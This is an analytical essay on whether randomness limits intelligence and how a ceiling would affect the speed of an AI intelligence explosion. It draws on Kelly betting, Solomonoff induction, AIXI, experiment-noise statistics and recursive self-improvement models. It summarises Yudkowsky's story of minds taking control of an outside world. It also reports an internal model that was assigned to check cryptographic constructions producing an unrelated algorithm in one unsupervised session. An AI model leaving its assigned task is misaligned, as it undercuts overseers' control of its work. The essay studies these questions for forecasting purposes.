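To illustrate a limit on stakes, Kelly describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Because his winnings can't compound, being right 60% of the time instead of 55% only doubles his average profit, from $100 to $200 after 1,000 bets at even odds.

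Bets that are not independent count as fewer bets. A thousand bets that all depend on one election amount to one bet, and a single bet with a 55% chance of winning gives a growth rate of only half a percent.

Kelly noted that when an outcome pays too well, other people's bets change the odds until it no longer does, and he thought that stock markets probably work in a similar way. Fees also have a large effect. If a winning $1 bet earns 90 cents instead of $1, the gambler who is right 55% of the time typically ends up with about 3 times their starting wealth, rather than 150 times.

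*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecasting company whose founder reported that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on real events. That is about 15.8 doublings. By Kelly's formula, someone who was right 55% of the time at even money could achieve this in about 2,200 independent bets, or ten a day, so such growth doesn't require extraordinary foresight. The result may not be typical, though, because founders whose bots lost money have less reason to report it.

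The same growth over another seven months would have produced more than $100 billion. The founder said this was impossible, because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and competitors with similar systems had arrived. According to Alexander's essay, a person can also usually bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects itself.

That limit would turn exponential growth into a steady income. A bettor who is right 55% of the time and stakes 10% of their wealth would reach a limit of $3,000 per bet once they had $30,000. From then on, each bet would add $300 on average. Getting from $30,000 to $2 million would take about 6,600 more bets, and each further million would take another 3,300.

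A small edge can be decisive even if it doesn't compound. Suppose two rivals compete in 1,000 independent rounds, and whoever wins more rounds wins the contest. A rival with a 55% chance of winning each round wins the contest about 99.9% of the time. In a decision that comes up only once, the same edge raises the chance of being right by only five percentage points.

### The best possible predictor

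Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, described an ideal predictor that helps answer how well any agent could do with unlimited computing power. It assigns a weight to every program that could be producing the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the predictor updates these weights and uses them to average the programs' predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this as a combination of two old principles: keep every explanation that fits the evidence, and prefer the simpler ones.

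Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment's true probabilities. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives Solomonoff's result for sequences of yes-or-no outcomes. The expected sum of the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, over all time, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K

The true environment starts with a weight of about 2^−K, so the predictor always gives what happens at least 2^−K times its true probability. Its total logarithmic score is therefore at most K bits, or K ln 2 nats, worse than that of someone who knows the true probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared error of each prediction is at most half its divergence from the true probabilities, which gives the bound.

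If K is 1,000 bits, for example, the total squared error is at most 347. On average, the predictor will be wrong by more than 10 percentage points at most 35,000 times, however long it runs. If the shortest program is a megabyte long, the limit rises to about 280 million times. So the ideal predictor learns simple worlds quickly, but the guarantee is much weaker for complicated ones.

These errors are distances from the true probabilities, not from the outcomes. On flips of the 90/10 coin, Solomonoff's predictor soon gives heads a probability near 90%, but it still gets one flip in ten wrong. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), if a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes E mistakes, Solomonoff's makes at most E plus a term proportional to √E.

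*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) extends the result to decisions whose losses lie between 0 and 1. Suppose K is 1,000 bits and an agent that knows the true probabilities loses a total of 1 million over 10 million decisions. Solomonoff's predictor would then lose at most 7.6% more. With a hundred times as many decisions, the excess would be under 1%. So the ideal predictor beats an ordinary one by learning quickly and finding regularities that others miss, but it does not remove the remaining randomness.

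### AIXI and the limits of superintelligence

Hutter's AIXI is an idealized agent that extends Solomonoff's predictor to choosing actions. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what it may learn along the way. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but says its main drawback is that no computer can run it.

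Leike and Hutter proved that no program can find AIXI's choices, however much computing power it has and however many times it revises its answer before settling on one. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equal in value, and a program may never be able to confirm the tie. They also showed that a program can eventually settle on nearly optimal choices by revising its answers, although an observer could not tell when it had finished.

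*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, puts AIXI at the upper end of a scale of intelligence. The scale uses the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average reward across all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler tasks. By definition, no agent scores higher than AIXI. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly the level of a median person, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as better than large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

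This shows that the scale has a top, but not how far below it people are on the tasks they care about. AIXI is best only on average, so another agent may beat it in a particular environment. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in ours. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many AI systems work together. Their reasons include practical advantages that tend to grow with computing power, such as running faster, remembering more and making exact copies.

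They also stress that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and list six kinds of limit on it:

| Kind of limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of light, the energy needed to erase information, and maximum speeds of computation |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms or economies take time when no simulation is accurate enough to replace them |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and building the others takes time and energy |
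| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit prediction and control |
| Complexity theory | Some problems need too much computation in the worst case, although approximate solutions often work well |
| Logic | Some questions have no answer that any program could find |

Environmental entropy falls mainly under ignorance, observability and controllability. The table has no numbers for it, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the limits do not make it easy to predict which concrete feats are possible. Their examples are curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, and restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

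This admission matters because people often cite such limits as if they ruled out particular achievements. We can calculate the limit for Kelly's gambler because we know the odds, the accuracy of the tips and the available bets. For ageing, nobody knows how much a doctor would have to measure in each patient, or how precisely a treatment would have to act. Treating ageing might require tracking a great many separate kinds of damage, or a treatment might work like the reset button and need hardly any information about the patient.

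## Which parts of AI research are limited by randomness

For a takeoff to happen, AI would have to do the research that makes AI better. That research includes proving theorems, writing software, running training experiments, and physical work such as making faster chips. Randomness hardly limits proofs or software, but it makes experiments expensive. Physical work is limited more by how long physical processes take.

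### Proofs and software

A precise mathematical question, like a chess position, is hard because of the computation it requires. Mathematics does have limits, since no program can decide every statement and some short theorems have only enormously long proofs, but randomness doesn't cause them.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with the company's model Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day, two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs checked the proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

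Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. But the accompanying 265-page draft guide for human readers still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. A shortened proof of about 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, so the first version was more than 200 times longer than necessary.

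The problem was solved without any new observations of the world, after 167 years of failed attempts. The proof shows that mathematicians had been well short of what was possible on at least one famous problem, but it doesn't show how many other open problems AI can solve.

Software with a complete specification is similar. Genewein and colleagues mention that Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, was ported from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel through which an ordinary user could gain full control of a machine.

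### A proved ceiling and an assumed one

Mathematicians can also prove that a ceiling exists. Training and running AI models consist largely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that methods can reach or get arbitrarily close to.

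*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains two AI-produced proofs about the exponent of matrix multiplication. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that the exponent is at most 9/4, and another in November that it is at least 9/4. Together they show that it is exactly 9/4, a result OpenAI also formalized in Lean. The October proof showed that fast methods exist without constructing them. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave an explicit algorithm.

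The table shows what these exponents would mean for matrices with a million rows and columns, ignoring constant factors.

| Method or bound | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 10¹⁸ |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Record before OpenAI's results | 2.371 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Proved optimum | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 10¹² |

The November proof supposes that some method beats 9/4. Such a method could repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows. So no such method exists. Any exact method for matrices of this size needs at least 1.6 × 10¹³ multiplications or divisions, however intelligent its inventor.

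Even this ceiling applies only to the number of arithmetic operations used to multiply arbitrary matrices exactly, and Maier notes that the result will not change practical computing. An engineer can still build faster chips, accept approximate answers, or find a way to avoid the multiplication.

Computer scientists had assumed, but not proved, a ceiling on how fast an algorithm could solve 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps. After decades without a substantially better one, researchers hypothesized that no algorithm could reduce the exponent below 2, and used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted it with an exponent of 1.9992. The paper also reduced the exponent for finding the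 shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

These improvements are tiny. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting any overhead. It would halve the work only once a list had about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. But the paper says its exponents "can certainly be improved", and nobody knows the lowest possible ones.

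How the algorithm was discovered is better evidence of headroom than the size of the saving. An internal Anthropic model was supposed to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. It came up with the algorithm instead, in one session that produced 16 million tokens with no human input. The algorithm computes only selected entries of a matrix product and builds on an identity published in 1981 and a multiplication method from 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success.

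The ingredients had been available for more than forty years, and experts had come close to the right combination. Their failure was evidence that the problem was hard for people, but only weak evidence of a ceiling. Experts were also wrong in the other direction, as many expected matrix multiplication to have an exponent of 2. Only a proof can distinguish a real limit of this kind from a long run of failures.

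### Why small improvements take hundreds of runs

Researchers have to try a new way of training a language model to find out whether it is better, because nobody can prove that it is. The results vary from run to run because training starts from random numbers and usually takes the data in a random order. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, and say that this comes largely from many small changes that add up. Small changes are the hardest to distinguish from the random variation between runs.

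Suppose σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs of the same recipe, and a new recipe improves the average by d. A researcher trains n models with each recipe and compares the two averages. The standard error of the difference is

σ√(2/n)

A test at 5% significance requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that test, the true improvement must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) gives

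n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/d)²

To detect an improvement as large as σ, a researcher needs 16 runs of each recipe. An improvement one fifth as large as σ takes about 400 runs of each, and one tenth as large takes about 1,600. A more intelligent researcher who runs the same experiment needs the same number.

Intelligence helps a great deal in choosing which ideas to test. Suppose each idea either improves the score by σ/5 or does nothing, so that each test takes about 800 runs. If one idea in ten works, and the test detects 80% of those that do, a researcher has to test 12.5 ideas on average to find an improvement, which takes 10,000 runs. If better judgement raises the share of ideas that work to half, the researcher needs only 2.5 ideas and 2,000 runs on average, which is 80% fewer runs with the same amount of noise.

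Findings are more trustworthy when a larger share of the ideas tested work. A useless idea has a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant improvement. When one idea in ten works, about 22% of the apparent improvements are false, compared with 3% when half of the ideas work.

A clever researcher can also redesign the experiment to need fewer runs. She can run the old and new recipes in pairs, with the same starting numbers and the same order of data. If the scores within a pair have a correlation of 0.9, about 40 pairs are as precise as 400 pairs of independent runs. The correlation may be lower, because training can amplify small differences. She can also test ten changes at once, switching each one on in a random half of the runs. If their effects simply add up, 800 runs can measure all ten, whereas separate tests would take 8,000.

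The figure of 400 is therefore the minimum for one experimental design, and a more intelligent researcher can find a better design. But no researcher, however intelligent, can get a reliable answer from a few noisy runs that don't contain one. How much this slows AI research also depends on how much computing power is available, which is a central question in models of takeoff.

### Predicting results before the experiment

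These savings are possible only if someone can tell good ideas from bad ones in advance. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of ideas from published AI papers. The task was to read descriptions of both ideas and say which had done better on a set of benchmarks.

Groups of five researchers who knew the topic judged 45 pairs about language processing. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool for searching older papers, was right 64.4% of the time.

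That is 29 pairs against 22, a gap that could be luck. The result for the full set of 1,585 pairs is much firmer. The trained system got 77% right, while GPT-4.1 without the training did about as well as chance. Published pairs might contain clues to which idea the authors favoured, but the system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won. It also got 63.6% right on a small set of unpublished projects.

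If Wen and colleagues had tested only the experts and the untrained models, the outcomes would have looked random. The descriptions contained information that helped predict the outcomes, but using it required learning from thousands of earlier comparisons. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that smaller models trained for this kind of task matched or outperformed leading general models.

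*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) studied the harder problem of predicting how much a particular change would help. The 2,653 experiments it collected on training and running models had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours, or 65 each on average. At that rate, the 800-run test of a small improvement would take more than 50,000 GPU-hours, so a prediction that avoids even a few such tests is valuable.

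The measure of success was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the results is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the real order. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.506 across five research settings without records of past experiments, and 0.774 with records of earlier experiments in the same setting. Records from other settings also helped, raising the average from 0.628 to 0.729 in a separate comparison.

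In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared the effects of records and more reasoning. Without records, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest level raised it to 0.892. Across the 13 models they tested there, the worst result with records was better than the best result without them.

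One would expect this if uncertainty about the results came mostly from missing observations, which more thinking cannot replace. AI developers accumulate past results as they do research, so a developer that keeps good records can predict better each year.

Reasoning is still useful when records are available, however. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters. Similar changes had usually helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But this recipe already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Claude, without seeing any records, had predicted that it would be worse by 0.035.

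Better predictions also improved the research itself, but by less. In a simulated project limited to 24 experiments, starting with records from the same setting increased the best gain by 15.8%. All versions could learn from their results as they went, and none could gain more than the best available idea allowed.

### Research judgement over a whole project

Researchers also have to design a series of experiments and decide what to conclude from each. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure this skill separately from programming skill. In its eight tasks, a person or a model proposes experiments, and the same AI programmer runs them for everyone. Each attempt can use one GPU for up to 40 hours.

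They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It needed roughly 17 hours of computing to get as far as the expert did in 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final score relative to the expert's has a doubling time of 14.6 months, and its growth has not accelerated. The two rates can differ because scores tend to level off during an attempt. If the last 20 hours add little to the expert's score, a slightly better researcher can reach that score in half the time. The efficiency trend therefore overstates how fast the models' results are improving.

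Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which the best achievable score is far above the experts' scores. For most of these tasks, the maximum is a theoretical limit of the data, such as its irreducible loss. Because the tasks were selected for their large room for improvement, they don't show that AI research in general has as much. The tasks also give quick, clear feedback, which many research questions do not.

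Models do less well at choosing their own questions. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments, five at a time. The models predicted each experiment's result and ranked the five. Other AI systems then ran nearly all of the experiments, and three AI auditors judged which of the five was the most valuable. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' choices more often than random picks would, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than the experiments the models had written down first.

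Of the 415 proposals, 194 were sound, valuable and new, and only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment in every trial. A test on only seven papers could easily have missed a moderate ability to rank experiments, so these results are better evidence about today's models than about any ceiling.

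*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what human researchers went on to publish. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in later papers. This measure would penalize a model with better judgement than people, because its best ideas would be ones that nobody had pursued, so *IdeaTaste* also had experts review proposals without knowing who had written them. Proposals that matched no human paper received the worst ratings, which suggests that they were weak rather than overlooked.

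But reviewers had to guess which ideas would succeed, and Wen's experts were no better than chance at a similar task. The only way to be sure is to carry out the unusual proposals. AI can now investigate a given problem better than experts can, but it still seems worse at deciding which problems deserve attention. People can make that decision, so randomness can't be what keeps the models below the human level.

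### How much could a mind infer from very little data?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the classic case that observations are rarely the bottleneck. In the story, a civilization much smarter than ours receives a few images from a universe outside its own. With years to study each image, it works out the physics of the outside world and eventually takes control of that world. Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

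The pseudonymous physicist titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that countless laws of physics would fit a few such frames. General relativity is also far more complicated than needed to explain the frames, so an agent that prefers simple explanations would have no reason to choose it.

A rough calculation supports this. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes the motion of a falling apple by less than one part in a billion, or under a nanometre over a one-metre fall. If the picture covers a height of one metre with a thousand rows of pixels, each pixel covers a millimetre, more than a million times the size of that change. So practically none of the millions of bits in the frames help to distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's.

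This does not refute Yudkowsky's exact claim, because an agent can consider a theory without any evidence for it. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry for general relativity decades before Einstein used it. Solomonoff's bound also implies that an ideal predictor would learn simple laws quickly, but only once it sees data that distinguishes those laws from the alternatives. An agent that has general relativity only as one of many possibilities cannot yet use it to build anything.

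In *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023), titotal made a related argument about materials and molecules. We know the equations that govern them, but the computation needed to solve those equations exactly grows exponentially with the number of particles. Describing 300 particles that each have two possible states can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Scientists therefore rely on approximations, and they need experiments to find out where the approximations fail. A superintelligence could presumably find better approximations, but it would still have to check them.

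AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives some support to both sides. It replaced months of laboratory work with a short computation, so the existing data contained much more than people had been able to extract. But it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over five decades. How much we can still learn from existing data is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs for proteins, particle physics and ageing.

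### What limits physical research

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that we should ask how much extra intelligence helps with each task, and what else the task requires. He listed five things that limit the benefit:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and building hardware takes time.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
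- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than we can.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down change.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation requires some minimum energy.

Only intrinsic complexity involves unpredictability that better measurements barely reduce. A need for data also involves uncertainty, but new instruments can remove it. The other three would slow research even if every outcome were perfectly predictable. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a drug extends the lives of mice may have to wait two or three years. A better scientist could choose a more promising drug. They could also find a chemical marker that reveals the effect within weeks, but they would first have to show that the marker is reliable.

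Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. He guessed that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He based this on his judgement of how far scientists could run more experiments in parallel and choose better ones, not on measurements. His list suggests that physical research will speed up less than mathematics, but it gives no reason to think that human scientists are already close to the best possible pace.

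| Task | Main source of limit | Evidence of headroom above people |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Computation and logic | Strong: the Riemann hypothesis, after 167 years |
| Lowering the exponent of matrix multiplication | A proved minimum of 9/4 | None left |
| Solving 3SUM faster | Unknown | The assumed limit of 2 was false, but the gain so far is tiny |
| Confirming a small improvement in training | Noise between runs | None for a fixed design, but better designs need fewer runs |
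| Choosing experiments on a given problem | Missing records, then noise | Good: the best model was 2.3 times as efficient as experts |
| Choosing which problems to study | Unclear, since feedback is slow | Little so far, as models still seem worse than people |
| Physical experiments | Real time and missing data | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |

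## What a ceiling would do to the speed of takeoff

Better AI can do more AI research, and that research makes AI better still. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. A ceiling would end the loop eventually, but takeoff could be very fast before then.

### The feedback loop

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI research that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let C be the cumulative research effort so far. Set both to 1 at the start. The *returns to research*, r, are the number of times A doubles when C doubles once, so

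A = C^r

Doubling A n times therefore takes a cumulative effort of 2^(n/r). Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. The effort supplied each month is then proportional to A. Around the nth doubling, the extra effort needed is proportional to 2^(n/r) and the monthly supply is proportional to 2^n, so the nth doubling takes a time proportional to

2^(n/r) / 2^n = 2^(n(1/r − 1))

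| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | More than 500 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. Even when r is 2, each doubling takes 41% more effort than the one before, but progress still speeds up because the supply of effort doubles.

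With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure anyone in the field expects this, but argues that such a model can still fit well over a huge range of capabilities before it breaks down. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, offers a warning from population research. A 1960 model extrapolated past accelerating growth and predicted an infinite world population by 2026, but more recent projections have it levelling off at around 11 billion.

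### Adding a ceiling

Computational and physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* A simple model has r fall linearly from 1.5 at the start to 0 at the ceiling. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, using the current value of r. r reaches 1 a third of the way to the ceiling, and after that each doubling takes longer than the last.

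| Distance to the ceiling | Acceleration ends after | Peak pace, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 doublings (a millionfold) | 7 doublings | About 2.4 times |
| 40 doublings (a trillionfold) | 13 doublings | About 5.7 times |
| 60 doublings | 20 doublings | About 14 times |

All three cases have a ceiling, but the takeoffs are very different. Doubling the distance to the ceiling squares the peak pace. Progress also stays fast for a while after the peak. The pace falls back to its starting level after about 12 doublings when the ceiling is 20 doublings away, and after about 23 when it is 40 away.

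This result depends heavily on the assumption that r falls in a straight line. If r stayed at 1.5 until just below a ceiling 20 doublings away, the pace would rise about a hundredfold instead of 2.4-fold. Anyone who argues that a ceiling implies a slow takeoff therefore has to show that the ceiling is close, or that returns start to fall long before it.

Nobody has a good estimate of the distance. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate it in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by interviewing people about how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain. In a LessWrong comment, the coauthor responsible for that part called the estimates especially speculative and agreed that it was fair to want a much wider range, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider range should also put more probability on a nearby ceiling.

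Ord lists several kinds of ceiling that could stop an intelligence explosion, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and training data. The first on his list, the limits of intelligence itself, is the only one for which he mentions chaotic systems that even an optimal reasoner couldn't predict. An explosion might well stop at one of the other ceilings first.

A loop can also have a speed limit. Ord calls the time it takes to go round the loop once the *generation time*. In a toy model from Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. If no generation can take less than three months, roughly the length of a large training run today, the first four doublings take 45 months. After that, speed doubles every three months, a 16-fold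 increase each year.

Ord proves that a loop with a minimum generation time can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. But takeoff could still be fast. If each three-month generation were ten times as good as the last, the gain would be 10,000-fold a year.

### Copies of a mind that can't get any better

In the basic model, A measures how much research a set of chips can do, not how good the best research is. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that a real model of an intelligence explosion is still missing. Even if randomness limits quality, and no system can ever judge research ideas better than the best human expert, engineers could still build systems that match that expert's judgement faster and with less compute, and run more copies of them.

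The gains could be very large. Genewein and colleagues use a conservative estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of 4 a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers one company's chips could replace. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. That works out to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

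A million copies of a Bayes-optimal forecaster with the same information all give the same forecast, so together they are no more accurate than one. Copies help only if they do different things, such as collecting different information or testing different ideas, but researchers who work in parallel often duplicate one another's work.

Tadepalli (2026) raises another objection in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The basic model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. This is a good reason to doubt that many mediocre AI systems could drive a takeoff. The objection is weaker if the ceiling is near the top of the human range, because every copy could then be as good as Radford.

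Tadepalli's own model has two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research it does per unit of computing on those tasks. If only people can do a share h of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

compared with people working alone. Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At σ = 0 it doesn't help at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61. If people have to do a tenth of the tasks, the limit is then about 370 times, but with σ at 0 it is only 10 times. Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms: if nine tenths of the steps become instantaneous and the rest can't speed up, the whole runs only ten times faster.

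Either number is a one-off gain. For progress to keep accelerating, the share of tasks that only people can do has to keep shrinking. Randomness is unlikely to stop that share from shrinking, because it affects people too. A task stays with people only if they have some skill or information that AI lacks.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. To turn these numbers into a speed, Chan and colleagues use a more general equation,

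dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where E is research effort. The parameter λ sets how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this version r is λ/β, and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The basic model is the case where λ is 1.

The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after nine doublings, which take about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

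A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow a λ above 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The example also assumes that r stays constant. If r fell in a straight line towards a ceiling 20 doublings away, acceleration would end after about six doublings, before the pace had risen tenfold.

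Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the estimates of r could be wrong. The data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to progress in capability and in efficiency separately, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The capability estimate is based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and the efficiency estimate mostly on earlier studies.

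| Kind of progress | Returns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of them, and the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves slowest, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest. Existing measurements of that rate differ by a factor of ten. So the most important unknown in this model is how efficiently AI can do research it can already do, which has little to do with environmental entropy.

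The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a more detailed model in which progress depends on how many experiments AI can run and on *research taste*, the skill of choosing good ones. In 38% of simulations with one developer's preferred settings, improvements in taste are enough on their own to keep progress accelerating. In the median simulation, AI takes five years to get from fully automating coding to being much better than the best people at nearly everything. If noise limits how well anyone can choose experiments, taste will eventually stop improving and so stop accelerating progress.

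AI Futures (2025) reported that its new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the new one assumes smaller speed-ups along the way. But METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing a single parameter can move this date from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether the length of tasks AI can handle grows faster than exponentially.

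In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research does not yet sustain itself. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They call the calculation rough and think the figure has been rising.

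Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If people still had to do the other 74% at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

### Researchers without enough chips

All of these calculations depend on AI researchers having enough computing power for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well research labour can replace computing power. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a growing AI workforce could keep speeding up progress with the same chips. The second model accounts for the fact that experiments may have to grow along with the largest AI systems. In that model, the elasticity of substitution is about zero, so more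 researchers achieve little without more chips.

The two models imply opposite answers to the question in the title, and the data are too limited to show which is right. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but it makes the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion, so experiments that have to keep up with those runs still need just as large a share of the chips. The answer depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones. Chan and colleagues think researchers could plausibly find better methods of extrapolation.

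Randomness affects takeoff most directly by making improvements to AI harder to test. Confirming a small improvement can take hundreds of noisy runs, so a company with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips might have far more ideas than it could test. This strengthens the case that computing power would limit the speed of takeoff, although better experimental designs and predictions would reduce the number of runs needed.

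### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

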